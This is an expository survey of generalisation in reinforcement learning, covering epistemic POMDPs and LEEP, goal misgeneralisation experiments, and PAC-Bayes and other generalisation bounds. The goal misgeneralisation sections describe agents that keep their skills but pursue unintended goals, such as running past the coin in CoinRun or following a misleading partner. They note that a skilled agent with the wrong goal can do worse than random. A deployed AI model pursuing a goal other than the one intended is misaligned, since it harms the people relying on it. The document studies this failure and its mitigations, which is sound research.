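Ghosh and colleagues formalise this argument. Let D be the evidence available in training, namely the dynamics and rewards of the training instances. Many complete environments M are consistent with D. In the picture task, these environments all give the training pictures the same labels but label some other pictures differently. Bayesian statistics assigns each M a prior probability before training, then updates these probabilities using D to give the posterior distribution P(M | D).

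The epistemic POMDP is an imaginary decision problem built from this posterior. At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment M from P(M | D), and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, the ordinary state. The problem is therefore partially observable even if each M would be fully observable on its own. A policy's expected return in it is

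J_po(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [J_M(π)],

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in environment M.

The right-hand side is also the return that someone who knows only D should expect from the policy at test time. So the best policy in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected test return. This holds only if the true environment is a random draw from the prior. Each M is an entire task family with all its instances, not a single level. The agent may know exactly which maze it is in and still be uncertain how that maze works.

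The epistemic POMDP resembles meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents such as RL² to adapt to whichever environment they meet. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from recorded data, explains that a meta-reinforcement learning agent actually faces a distribution of environments, whereas in the epistemic POMDP there is one true environment and the distribution reflects only the agent's uncertainty about it.

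### What the best policy looks like under uncertainty

The best policy in a POMDP usually needs memory, because each reward and each new state is evidence about what is hidden. In the picture task, the best policy works by elimination. A policy without memory can't do this, so it does best by randomising. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without discounting, such a policy should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability.

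Suppose one label has a posterior probability of 90% and another 10%. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best policy without memory picks the likelier label 75% of the time. It makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for the process of elimination. A policy that always picks the likelier label would never stop guessing in the 10% of cases where the other label is correct.

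The best policy may take an action that is wrong in every environment the agent considers possible. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two equally likely environments and three actions.

| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy without memory should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either environment. A method that finds the best policy for each environment and then chooses among those policies would therefore not find this answer. In a long enough episode, an agent with memory would do better to press a switch once and learn from the reward which environment it is in.

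Many algorithms encourage a policy to act somewhat randomly everywhere by rewarding the entropy, or spread, of its action probabilities. This can help in tasks like the picture task, but it can also fail badly. Suppose a tree of paths has ten forks in a row, and the reward is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. A policy without memory should choose at random at the first fork and then keep going in the same direction, which finds the reward on half of its attempts. If it also turned the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, its success rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. Randomness is useful only where the agent is uncertain, but a general entropy bonus rewards it everywhere.

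### LEEP

Computing a posterior over entire environments isn't practical for games with image observations. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. It draws four samples, with replacement, from the training levels, so that each of four policies has its own set of levels, partly overlapping with the others. Each policy trains on its own set with PPO, plus a penalty for differing from a combined policy:

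π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_a′ max_i π_i(a′ | s).

LEEP combines four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. With two policies, one going left with probability 0.9 and the other going right with probability 0.8, the combined policy would go left about 53% of the time. If both went left with probability 0.9, so would the combined policy. The four policies tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so LEEP randomises most where the training levels leave the correct action unclear.

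Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five runs per game. LEEP's test returns were clearly higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In Bigfish they were about the same as PPO's but varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. In Maze and Heist, an ensemble of four policies without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so part of LEEP's gain comes from using several policies.

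This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but it covers only four of the 16 Procgen games. Ghosh and colleagues chose those four because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them, and they set the strength of the penalty using one of them, Maze. They call LEEP a crude approximation, since four samples can represent only a little of the agent's uncertainty, and they could not train more policies without running short of graphics memory. LEEP's policies also don't remember earlier steps, so they can hedge between actions but can't rule one out after it fails.

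Zisselman and colleagues' 2025 experiments support the broader idea that searching generalises better than going straight to a known goal. A good way of searching works in many mazes, unlike a route to the goal, which is correct in only one. The researchers asked people to play Procgen's Maze and Heist with most of the screen hidden, so that the players had to explore. They then trained a policy to copy these players, but let it see the whole screen. The training data had 20 demonstrations of each of 200 levels. On new levels, this policy did better than one that copied players who had seen everything. The same approach helped a real robot insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes.

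### The coin at the end of the level

An agent's uncertainty about its environment can include what earns the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. A learning algorithm can misgeneralise whenever two settings of a network's weights both do well in training but behave differently in the test. This is called underspecification, because the training data do not specify which of the two is wanted. Which one the network learns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on its inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others.

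The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game with one coin in each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the far right of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

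Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward was specified correctly, since it came only from the coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped further.

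It is hard to say exactly what goal the agents had learned, since they might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future return and helps train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy therefore favoured moving right while its critic favoured the wall, although both had learned from the same levels.

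In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

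### A change that the agent causes itself

In two of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent's own behaviour creates the unfamiliar situation. One is a grid world where the agent receives a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields give no reward, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, and then ran it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterwards, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

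In the other grid world, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test. At first it is so bad at chopping that any improvement raises its reward, so its experience does not distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. Once it becomes skilful, it usually cuts down every tree. It then earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing.

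Shah and colleagues also found an example that nobody had designed. An existing agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a three-dimensional world, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner anyway and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its negative rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it instead got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

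### Lost skill or the wrong goal

A drop in return can't show which of these failures has occurred. Suppose two policies each play 100 CoinRun levels in which the coin has been moved, with these invented results.

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 59 | 59 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 41 | 4 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 37 |

Both policies have the same return, but policy A needs more practice with obstacles, while policy B handles them well and needs training levels that separate the coin from the end wall. Giving policy B more obstacle practice might only make it run past the coin more reliably. The difference also matters for safety, because a policy that has lost its skills tends to achieve little, while a skilled policy with the wrong goal can do worse than random, as the agent with the misleading partner did.

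An agent can earn a fairly good return while pursuing the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected 59.13% of the coins, but a simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected 55.50%. The trained agent picked up most of its coins because they were in its way. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

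Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that uses the agent's whole path instead of its return. The test compares how probable the path is if it came from an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over a list of possible goals, and if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that isn't aimed at anything. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and its path is more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point.

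The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a sensible list of possible goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also lacks a formal criterion for low reward. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the policy must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if it would need little further tuning to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. In principle, one could check this by briefly training policy B on levels with moved coins.

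### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

The 2% result suggests including training levels where the intended goal and rival goals call for different actions, but designers may not know what the rival goals are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose a way to find such levels automatically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their method uses regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the policy's own return.

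Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner on 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. Ordinary training maximises this average imperfectly, so it may produce either mouse. On levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 and the cheese-seeking mouse has none. Minimax regret training minimises the largest regret by using an adversary that keeps choosing levels where the current policy's regret is high, which doesn't require a list of possible wrong goals.

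Regret is a better criterion for choosing training levels than low return. An adversary that sought the lowest return could keep choosing unsolvable levels, where every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Those levels have no regret, because even the best policy scores zero on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the minimax regret optimum can't misgeneralise on any mix of the levels available to the adversary, while a policy that nearly maximises average return can.

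They tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from a wrong one. Domain randomisation needed such levels to make up about 10% of training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun, so the share needed depends on the game. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, ACCEL, also created new levels by making small edits to high-regret ones. When it could calculate the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

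In most applications, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it. A more realistic version of the experiment used the highest return that the agent had ever achieved on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and understated the policy's regret. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The adversary also can't find distinguishing levels if neither the generator nor the edits can produce them. The reward has to be correct on those levels too, so somebody must already have decided whether the coin or the end of the level matters.

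Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve that ambiguity after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two hypotheses about what its original reward was for. A person picked the right one, and the agent then trained on new levels using its own estimate of that reward. It collected 71.70% of the coins. A version without human help pursued both possible goals at once and collected 65.42%. This is a modest improvement over the baseline of 59.13%, and it isn't zero-shot, because the agent practised on levels of the test type.

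*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives agents that plan by setting themselves intermediate targets an estimator that can reject bad targets, including ones the agent could never reach. But checking whether a target is reachable would not be enough in CoinRun, because the end of the level is reachable even when it is the wrong target.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

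Designers could choose training levels more efficiently if they knew in advance which goals an agent was likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and another 96 to reach one kind and then a different kind. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

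Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their preferences among such objects were fairly consistent. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest.

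These preferences depended on the whole course of training. Agents that had first learned to seek one object continued to value its features after learning to seek another. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to the agents' convolutional networks. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line also had a convolutional network, and it mostly followed colour. The type of network evidently doesn't determine the preference on its own, and the particular shapes and colours may matter too.

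Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model represents the agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training on each goal would change them. They fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, but it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in succession. A version that ignored the order of the two goals did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent trained on. All of this evidence comes from one algorithm and one network design in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, which may not hold for goals that are harder to break into parts.

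## What can be proved about performance on new tasks?

The no-free-lunch argument rules out any guarantee about unseen tasks that makes no assumption about how they relate to the training tasks. A useful theorem would combine a checkable assumption with quantities measured during training to give a lower bound on the expected return in new instances, and that bound would have to be high enough to matter. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a proof that the average will be at least −0.3 is correct but worthless, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

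Some theorems assume that training and test instances come from the same distribution, and bound the error using the number of training instances. Others allow test instances to differ from training instances but assume that the difference is small in some precise sense.

### Counting training instances

Suppose someone fixes a policy, draws n instances at random and runs the policy once in each. The average return estimates the policy's expected return, with a standard error proportional to 1/√n. Training breaks this argument, because it favours policies that happen to suit the sampled instances. One remedy is to prove a limit that holds for every possible policy at once. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version for K possible policies and returns between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over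 the draw of n training episodes, the training average of every policy lies within

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of its expected return. If each episode takes place in a newly drawn instance, n is the number of training instances.

For a single policy and δ = 0.01, 265 instances bring this limit down to 0.1. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With that many possible settings, reaching 0.1 requires about 1.1 billion instances, compared with the 200 that Procgen's easy mode supplies.

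The formula holds only if the training instances are independent draws from the same distribution as the test instances. It has no term for a difference between the training and test distributions, so it gives no guarantee for contexts outside the training support, however large n is.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Counting every possible network is wasteful, because training ends up in a small region of the possible weights. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead charge for how far training has moved from a starting guess. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots in unfamiliar environments. Before seeing any environment, the researcher chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training replaces it with another distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Each run has a cost between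 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the researcher must be able to compute this cost in every training environment. If the N training environments are independent draws from the test distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ training cost + √([KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)).

KL(P ‖ P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when P and P₀ are the same and grows as P concentrates on policies that were improbable under P₀. Unlike the prior in the epistemic POMDP, P₀ doesn't have to be realistic, because a poor choice weakens the bound but can't make it false.

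With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square-root penalty is 0.10 for a divergence of 10, 0.71 for a divergence of 1,000 and 2.2 for a divergence of 10,000. A million network weights that each contribute only 0.01 to the divergence give a total of 10,000, which makes the bound vacuous.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore began with a very small set of policies, 50 steering rules for a simulated vehicle. The vehicle had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders, using a sensor that measured distances along 20 rays. The table compares the success rates guaranteed with 99% confidence to the rates measured in 100,000 further environments. The guarantees come from a slightly tighter form of the bound.

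| Training environments | Guaranteed success, % | Measured success, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
| 500 | 86.5 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| 10,000 | 90.4 | 91.7 |

These guarantees are informative, but they get weaker as the steering rule becomes more flexible, whether or not the flexibility hurts performance. A more flexible rule with ten adjustable numbers did slightly better in practice, at 92.5% after training on 100 environments, but its guarantee fell to 77.6%.

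The method also worked for a neural network that chose where a robot arm should grasp an object. After training on 2,000 objects, the network had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new ones. However, most of the network came ready-made from image recognition and stayed fixed, so the bound had to cover only the last three layers. The network also made only one decision per object, so errors could not build up over a long sequence of actions.

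An ordinary test on held-out instances also gives a guarantee, often a better one. If a policy succeeds in 91.2% of 1,000 fresh environments, its true success rate is above about 89% with 99% confidence, compared with 87.9% from the PAC-Bayes bound. But the PAC-Bayes bound needs no fresh environments, which matters when each one is a physical object or a building. It can also serve as the training objective. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), researchers in robot learning use such bounds in both ways.

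Majumdar and colleagues also extended their bound to cover every test distribution whose divergence from the training distribution stays below a known cap. In their example, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger in testing than in training, and the cap was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was 91.8%. Training on the test distribution would have raised the guarantee to 89.0%. They could calculate the cap because they had written both distributions. The divergence is infinite whenever the test distribution includes contexts outside the training support, so the extended bound covers changes in how common an obstacle is, but not new kinds of obstacle.

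### Newer bounds for deep networks

The basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. The data are not independent because each state in an episode depends on the one before. Majumdar and colleagues avoided the problem of dependence between steps by treating a whole environment as one data point.

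Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, instead account for the dependence in their bound. They do this by including the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the current state no longer depends on the starting state. The bound gives informative guarantees for a standard deep algorithm on several simulated control tasks, whereas earlier bounds of this type were vacuous for long episodes. However, the guarantee covers only new episodes in the same environment, so it would not apply if, for example, a robot's mass changed.

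The largest networks with an informative bound are language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models with billions of weights that receive rewards for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Each prompt is an instance. The bound charges for C, the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. For m training prompts, n sampled answers per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward on new prompts is at least the training average minus

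(1 + 1/√n) · √([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m)).

With 10,000 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and δ = 0.01, the bound's penalty is 0.08 for a change that takes 100 bits to describe and more than 7 for one that takes a million bits. So ordinary fine-tuning makes changes far too large for the bound to be useful.

However, the bound depends only on the final change, not on the search that produced it. Zhu and colleagues trained a model in the usual way, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers. The resulting changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first model's, and the compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the first model's performance. In four domains, including programming and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning and within 6% to 11%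 of what the fine-tuned models actually reached.

This is an advance because the bounds are informative for networks of practical size. They still require independent prompts from the test distribution and an original model fixed before those prompts were drawn. For prompts from another distribution, the method needs a sample of them with checkable answers. The bound then has no complexity penalty and reduces to the ordinary guarantee from a held-out test. Zisselman and colleagues' bound for policies that copy an expert also assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from the task distribution.

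### The simulation lemma

Where the test instances come from another distribution, a theorem has to use some measure of how much the instances differ. The classical result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state for instances that share the same states and actions. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and let the return always lie between 0 and 1. Let ξ_r be the largest difference between the two instances' rewards for any state and action. Let ξ_tr be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Then for every policy π,

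|V₁(π) − V₂(π)| ≤ H(ξ_r + ξ_tr),

where V₁(π) and V₂(π) are the policy's expected returns in the two instances.

This follows from running the same policy in both instances side by side. The rewards differ by at most ξ_r at each of the H steps. The two runs also diverge with probability at most ξ_tr at each step, and because no run can earn more than 1 in total, diverging adds at most 1 to the difference in their total rewards.

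If two instances have identical transitions and 100-step episodes, and their rewards differ by at most 0.001 per step, then a policy's returns in the two instances differ by at most 0.1. The best policy for one instance therefore comes within 0.2 of the best possible return in the other. If rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the limit on the difference in returns is 1. Returns between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that, so the lemma gives no information about them.

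The lemma is also weak because it uses the largest difference over all states and actions. If someone moves one wall in a maze, a step that used to succeed now fails, so ξ_tr is 1 even if the policy never goes near that wall. The same problem occurs in a physics simulator with no randomness. If a slightly slipperier floor shifts a robot's next position by a millimetre, the two next-state distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is again 1.

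### Weak Proximity and the hidden path

Generalisation may still succeed when a bound is vacuous, so Malik and colleagues asked whether it becomes easy under a further assumption, which they call Weak Proximity. This requires that the instances have similar rewards and transitions in the sense above, and that a single policy, started from the usual starting state, comes within α of the best possible return in each instance.

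They prove that this is not enough. In one family with α = 0, identical transitions and rewards that differ by order 1/H, finding a good general policy can take on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries. Here |A| is the number of actions, d is the number of values that describe a state and action, and a query returns the reward and next state after one action. "Good" means within ¼ of the best average return that a simple linear rule could achieve. The result holds even though an agent can quickly solve any single instance, query any state without travelling there, and draw new instances without using queries.

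The proof uses a game of left-or-right choices whose states form a tree with H levels. Malik and colleagues pick a secret state on the bottom level. The path to it is the same in every instance and always earns a total reward of 1. This path runs through one of the many subtrees that begin halfway down, and each of the other subtrees contains a decoy path that also earns 1. The decoys' positions vary between instances.

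An agent facing one instance can choose any subtree, search a limited number of states near its top until it finds a reward, and then follow the rewards to the bottom. This path is almost certainly a decoy, which is optimal in this instance but nearly worthless in the others. Every path except the secret one has an average return of at most 2/H. To do well across the family, the agent has to find the subtree with the secret path, which is the same in every instance, and nothing in the upper half of the tree shows which subtree that is.

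With 100 levels there are 2⁴⁹ subtrees, or about 560 trillion. Checking them one at a time takes closer to 2^(H/2) queries than to the theorem's 2^H, because an agent that has found a decoy in one subtree can look for the same pattern in the others. Both numbers grow exponentially with H, so the conclusion still holds.

An agent could also skip learning a general policy and solve each new instance from scratch, which takes few queries in this family. Malik and colleagues prove that training in advance can't substantially reduce that number unless the training itself takes exponentially many queries. They also prove matching results for a family with identical rewards and slightly different transitions.

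The theorem is a worst-case result, establishing that at least one such family exists. Its proof builds a family in which the descriptions of states contain no information about rewards and the policy can't tell which instance it is in. A CoinRun screen, by contrast, shows the coin and the obstacles, so the theorem doesn't predict failure in CoinRun. It does show that small differences in rewards and a shared optimal policy aren't sufficient in general.

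### Strong Proximity

Generalisation becomes tractable under Strong Proximity, which requires a single policy to come within α of the best possible return in every instance and from every state, including states the policy would never reach. The tree fails this condition because the best continuation from the top of a subtree with decoys depends on the instance.

Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm for instances with the same deterministic transitions. It builds up a sequence of actions one step at a time:

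1. Draw a number of instances and replay the actions chosen so far, which lead to the same state in all of them.
2. Try each available action in each instance, and add its reward to an estimate of the best return obtainable afterwards.
3. Average these totals over the instances and keep the action with the highest average.

This procedure would go wrong near the top of the tree, because both branches lead to a path worth 1 in every instance and so have the same average. Strong Proximity rules out such misleading ties. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's average return is then within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best possible, where β is the error in the estimates from step 2. The algorithm needs (H²/ε²) ln(2H|A|/δ) instances for each action it chooses.

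This number grows only polynomially with H, but it can still be very large. With H = 100, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm draws about 10.6 million instances per step, or more than a billion in all. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the shared policy is imperfect, since an α of 0.001 adds 0.3 to the possible loss. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting and regard their condition as preliminary.

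The guarantee does not contain ξ_r, so rewards may differ by any amount between instances as long as the same policy is nearly optimal in all of them.

Another worst-case result concerns instances that the agent can't identify. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that faces one of M possible instances, chosen at random at the start of each episode, and doesn't know which. With S states and A actions, learning a nearly optimal policy can take on the order of (SA)^M episodes. For ten states and two actions, that is about 400 episodes with two instances and 10 trillion with ten, ignoring constant factors. The number becomes polynomial if the instances' dynamics differ enough and the learner starts with a good estimate of them. Greater differences can make learning easier because they help the agent work out which instance it is in.

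### Smooth physics

A natural assumption about robots and other physical systems is that small causes have small effects. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can magnify a difference in its input. Wang and colleagues apply this idea after separating the randomness from the policy. They draw all the random numbers for an episode in advance, so the states are fully determined by those numbers and the policy's actions. Zhu and colleagues later used the same method for a language model's random choice of words.

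In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the key quantity is

ν = L_s + L_a · L_π.

L_s and L_a are the Lipschitz constants of the next state with respect to the current state and the action, and L_π is that of the action with respect to the state. If the test environment shifts every transition by at most ζ, the expected return changes by at most

L_r · ζ · Σ_t γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1),

where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, γ is the discount factor and t runs over the steps of the episode. For 100 steps without discounting, the sum is about 910 if ν = 0.9 and about 1.5 million if ν = 1.1. The theorem is useful for systems that settle down after a disturbance, but not for a walking robot that can trip.

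An experiment with a simulated linear system supported part of this analysis. When the shift in the transitions increased from 1 to 1,000, the gap between training and test return over 128 steps grew from 11 to 73,300. With shifts of the same sizes in the starting state, the gap stayed between about 0.48 and 0.66. The theorem also includes a penalty for limited training data, which grows with the square root of the number of weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can't explain why very large networks generalise. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends their approach to test environments with visual distractions.

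A sharper result is possible if the researcher knows how the physics depends on the context. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context c₀ and approximate its neighbours with straight lines. If f(s, a, c) is the next state, they replace it with

f(s, a, c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀),

where the derivative at c₀ describes how the next state responds to a small change in, say, gravity. They approximate the reward in the same way.

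The standard Bellman equation defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Chapman and colleagues use the approximate rewards and transitions in this equation and call the result the context-enhanced Bellman equation. They prove that, for a fixed policy, its values differ from the true ones by at most a constant times the squared distance |c − c₀|². Doubling the distance therefore quadruples this limit, for example from 0.02 to 0.08. As long as these errors are small, a policy that is nearly optimal for the approximate equation is also nearly optimal for the true one.

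The conditions are strict, requiring that the agent observe the context and the derivatives and that both the physics and the policy be smooth. This excludes level seeds, because a maze has no derivative with respect to its seed. The discount factor γ must also be small enough. If nearby states stay equally far apart after a step and the policy's Lipschitz constant is 1, γ must be below ½, whereas researchers commonly use values near 0.99. With γ below ½, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

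In practice, the idea worked in cases that the theorem may not cover. Chapman and colleagues used it for data augmentation, estimating from each recorded step what would have happened in nearby contexts. They trained ten policies per method on each continuous task. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target torque, augmentation consistently beat ordinary training and matched or exceeded training on real data from nearby contexts. With augmentation, a running robot did nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as in its training context. At target speeds above 2.6, ordinary training did better than augmentation, which is consistent with the method being accurate only near the training context.

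### Small sets of abstract states

The results for smooth physics concern contexts close to the training context. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study test tasks that are much larger than the training tasks. They assume that the agent uses an abstraction, a rule that sorts histories (everything the agent has observed and done so far) into a limited number of abstract states. The agent behaves the same way after any two histories in the same abstract state. The training and test tasks differ only in where the agent starts, and they may have no starting states in common.

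Their theorem limits the return that the agent loses on the test task, compared with the best possible policy. Up to constant factors, the limit is

(approximation error + estimation error) / (1 − γ).

The approximation error measures how badly the abstract states misrepresent the real rewards and transitions. The estimation error measures how much the rewards and transitions between abstract states differ from training to testing. Both errors weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the test task. A large difference in a rarely visited state therefore adds little to either error, whereas the simulation lemma would count it in full.

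A children's game illustrates the bound. An agent on an endless grid looks for a hidden goal and learns only whether its last move took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from 50 steps away. The abstraction keeps only the last few moves and responses. Remembering one or two steps led to many mistakes, because such a short history often doesn't show which direction the goal is in. Remembering four steps worked best. Longer histories did worse because each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight. Many of the histories that came up in the test had never occurred in training, and in those cases the agent had to move at random.

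With four directions and two responses, the agent only needs to know which way to head, and that knowledge is equally useful whether the goal is 5 steps away or 50. The agent made more mistakes when the goal was farther away, but not more in proportion to the distance. Mustakim and Lehnert calculated this policy by listing the possible histories instead of training a network, so the experiment isolates the effect of the abstraction.

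Mustakim and Lehnert's theorem doesn't prove their conclusion that a small set of abstract states may be necessary for generalising to larger tasks. It gives only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit can rise while the loss itself stays low. Their formula for the best number of abstract states also assumes that the visiting frequencies in training and testing are random draws from a uniform distribution, and there is no reason to expect this of real tasks. The result also doesn't imply that smaller networks generalise better. In CoinRun the larger network did much better on new levels, and a network with many weights can still treat many histories alike. Mustakim and Lehnert leave open how an agent could learn a suitable abstraction.

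### Quantities that nobody can measure

Some terms in these theorems are easy to calculate, such as the divergence between two distributions over weights or the number of bits in a compressed file. But a researcher cannot establish from the training data that future instances will come from the same distribution, and cannot bound the divergence between the training and test distributions without knowing both.

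Even with the complete network, a researcher cannot compute the exact Lipschitz constant if the network is large, and the available upper bounds are loose. Wang and colleagues used a substitute based on the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Across seven settings, this substitute ranged from about 33,000 to 2.2 million, while the measured generalisation gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.55. Because the theorem raises ν to the power of the episode length, putting numbers this large into ν gives a bound too large to be useful.

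The simulation lemma requires knowing the largest difference in rewards and transitions over every state and action. A game with image observations has far too many states to check, and a sample can easily miss the largest difference. Strong Proximity is even harder to verify, because α depends on the best possible return from every state of every instance. Anyone who could compute those returns would already know how to act optimally and wouldn't need to train a policy.

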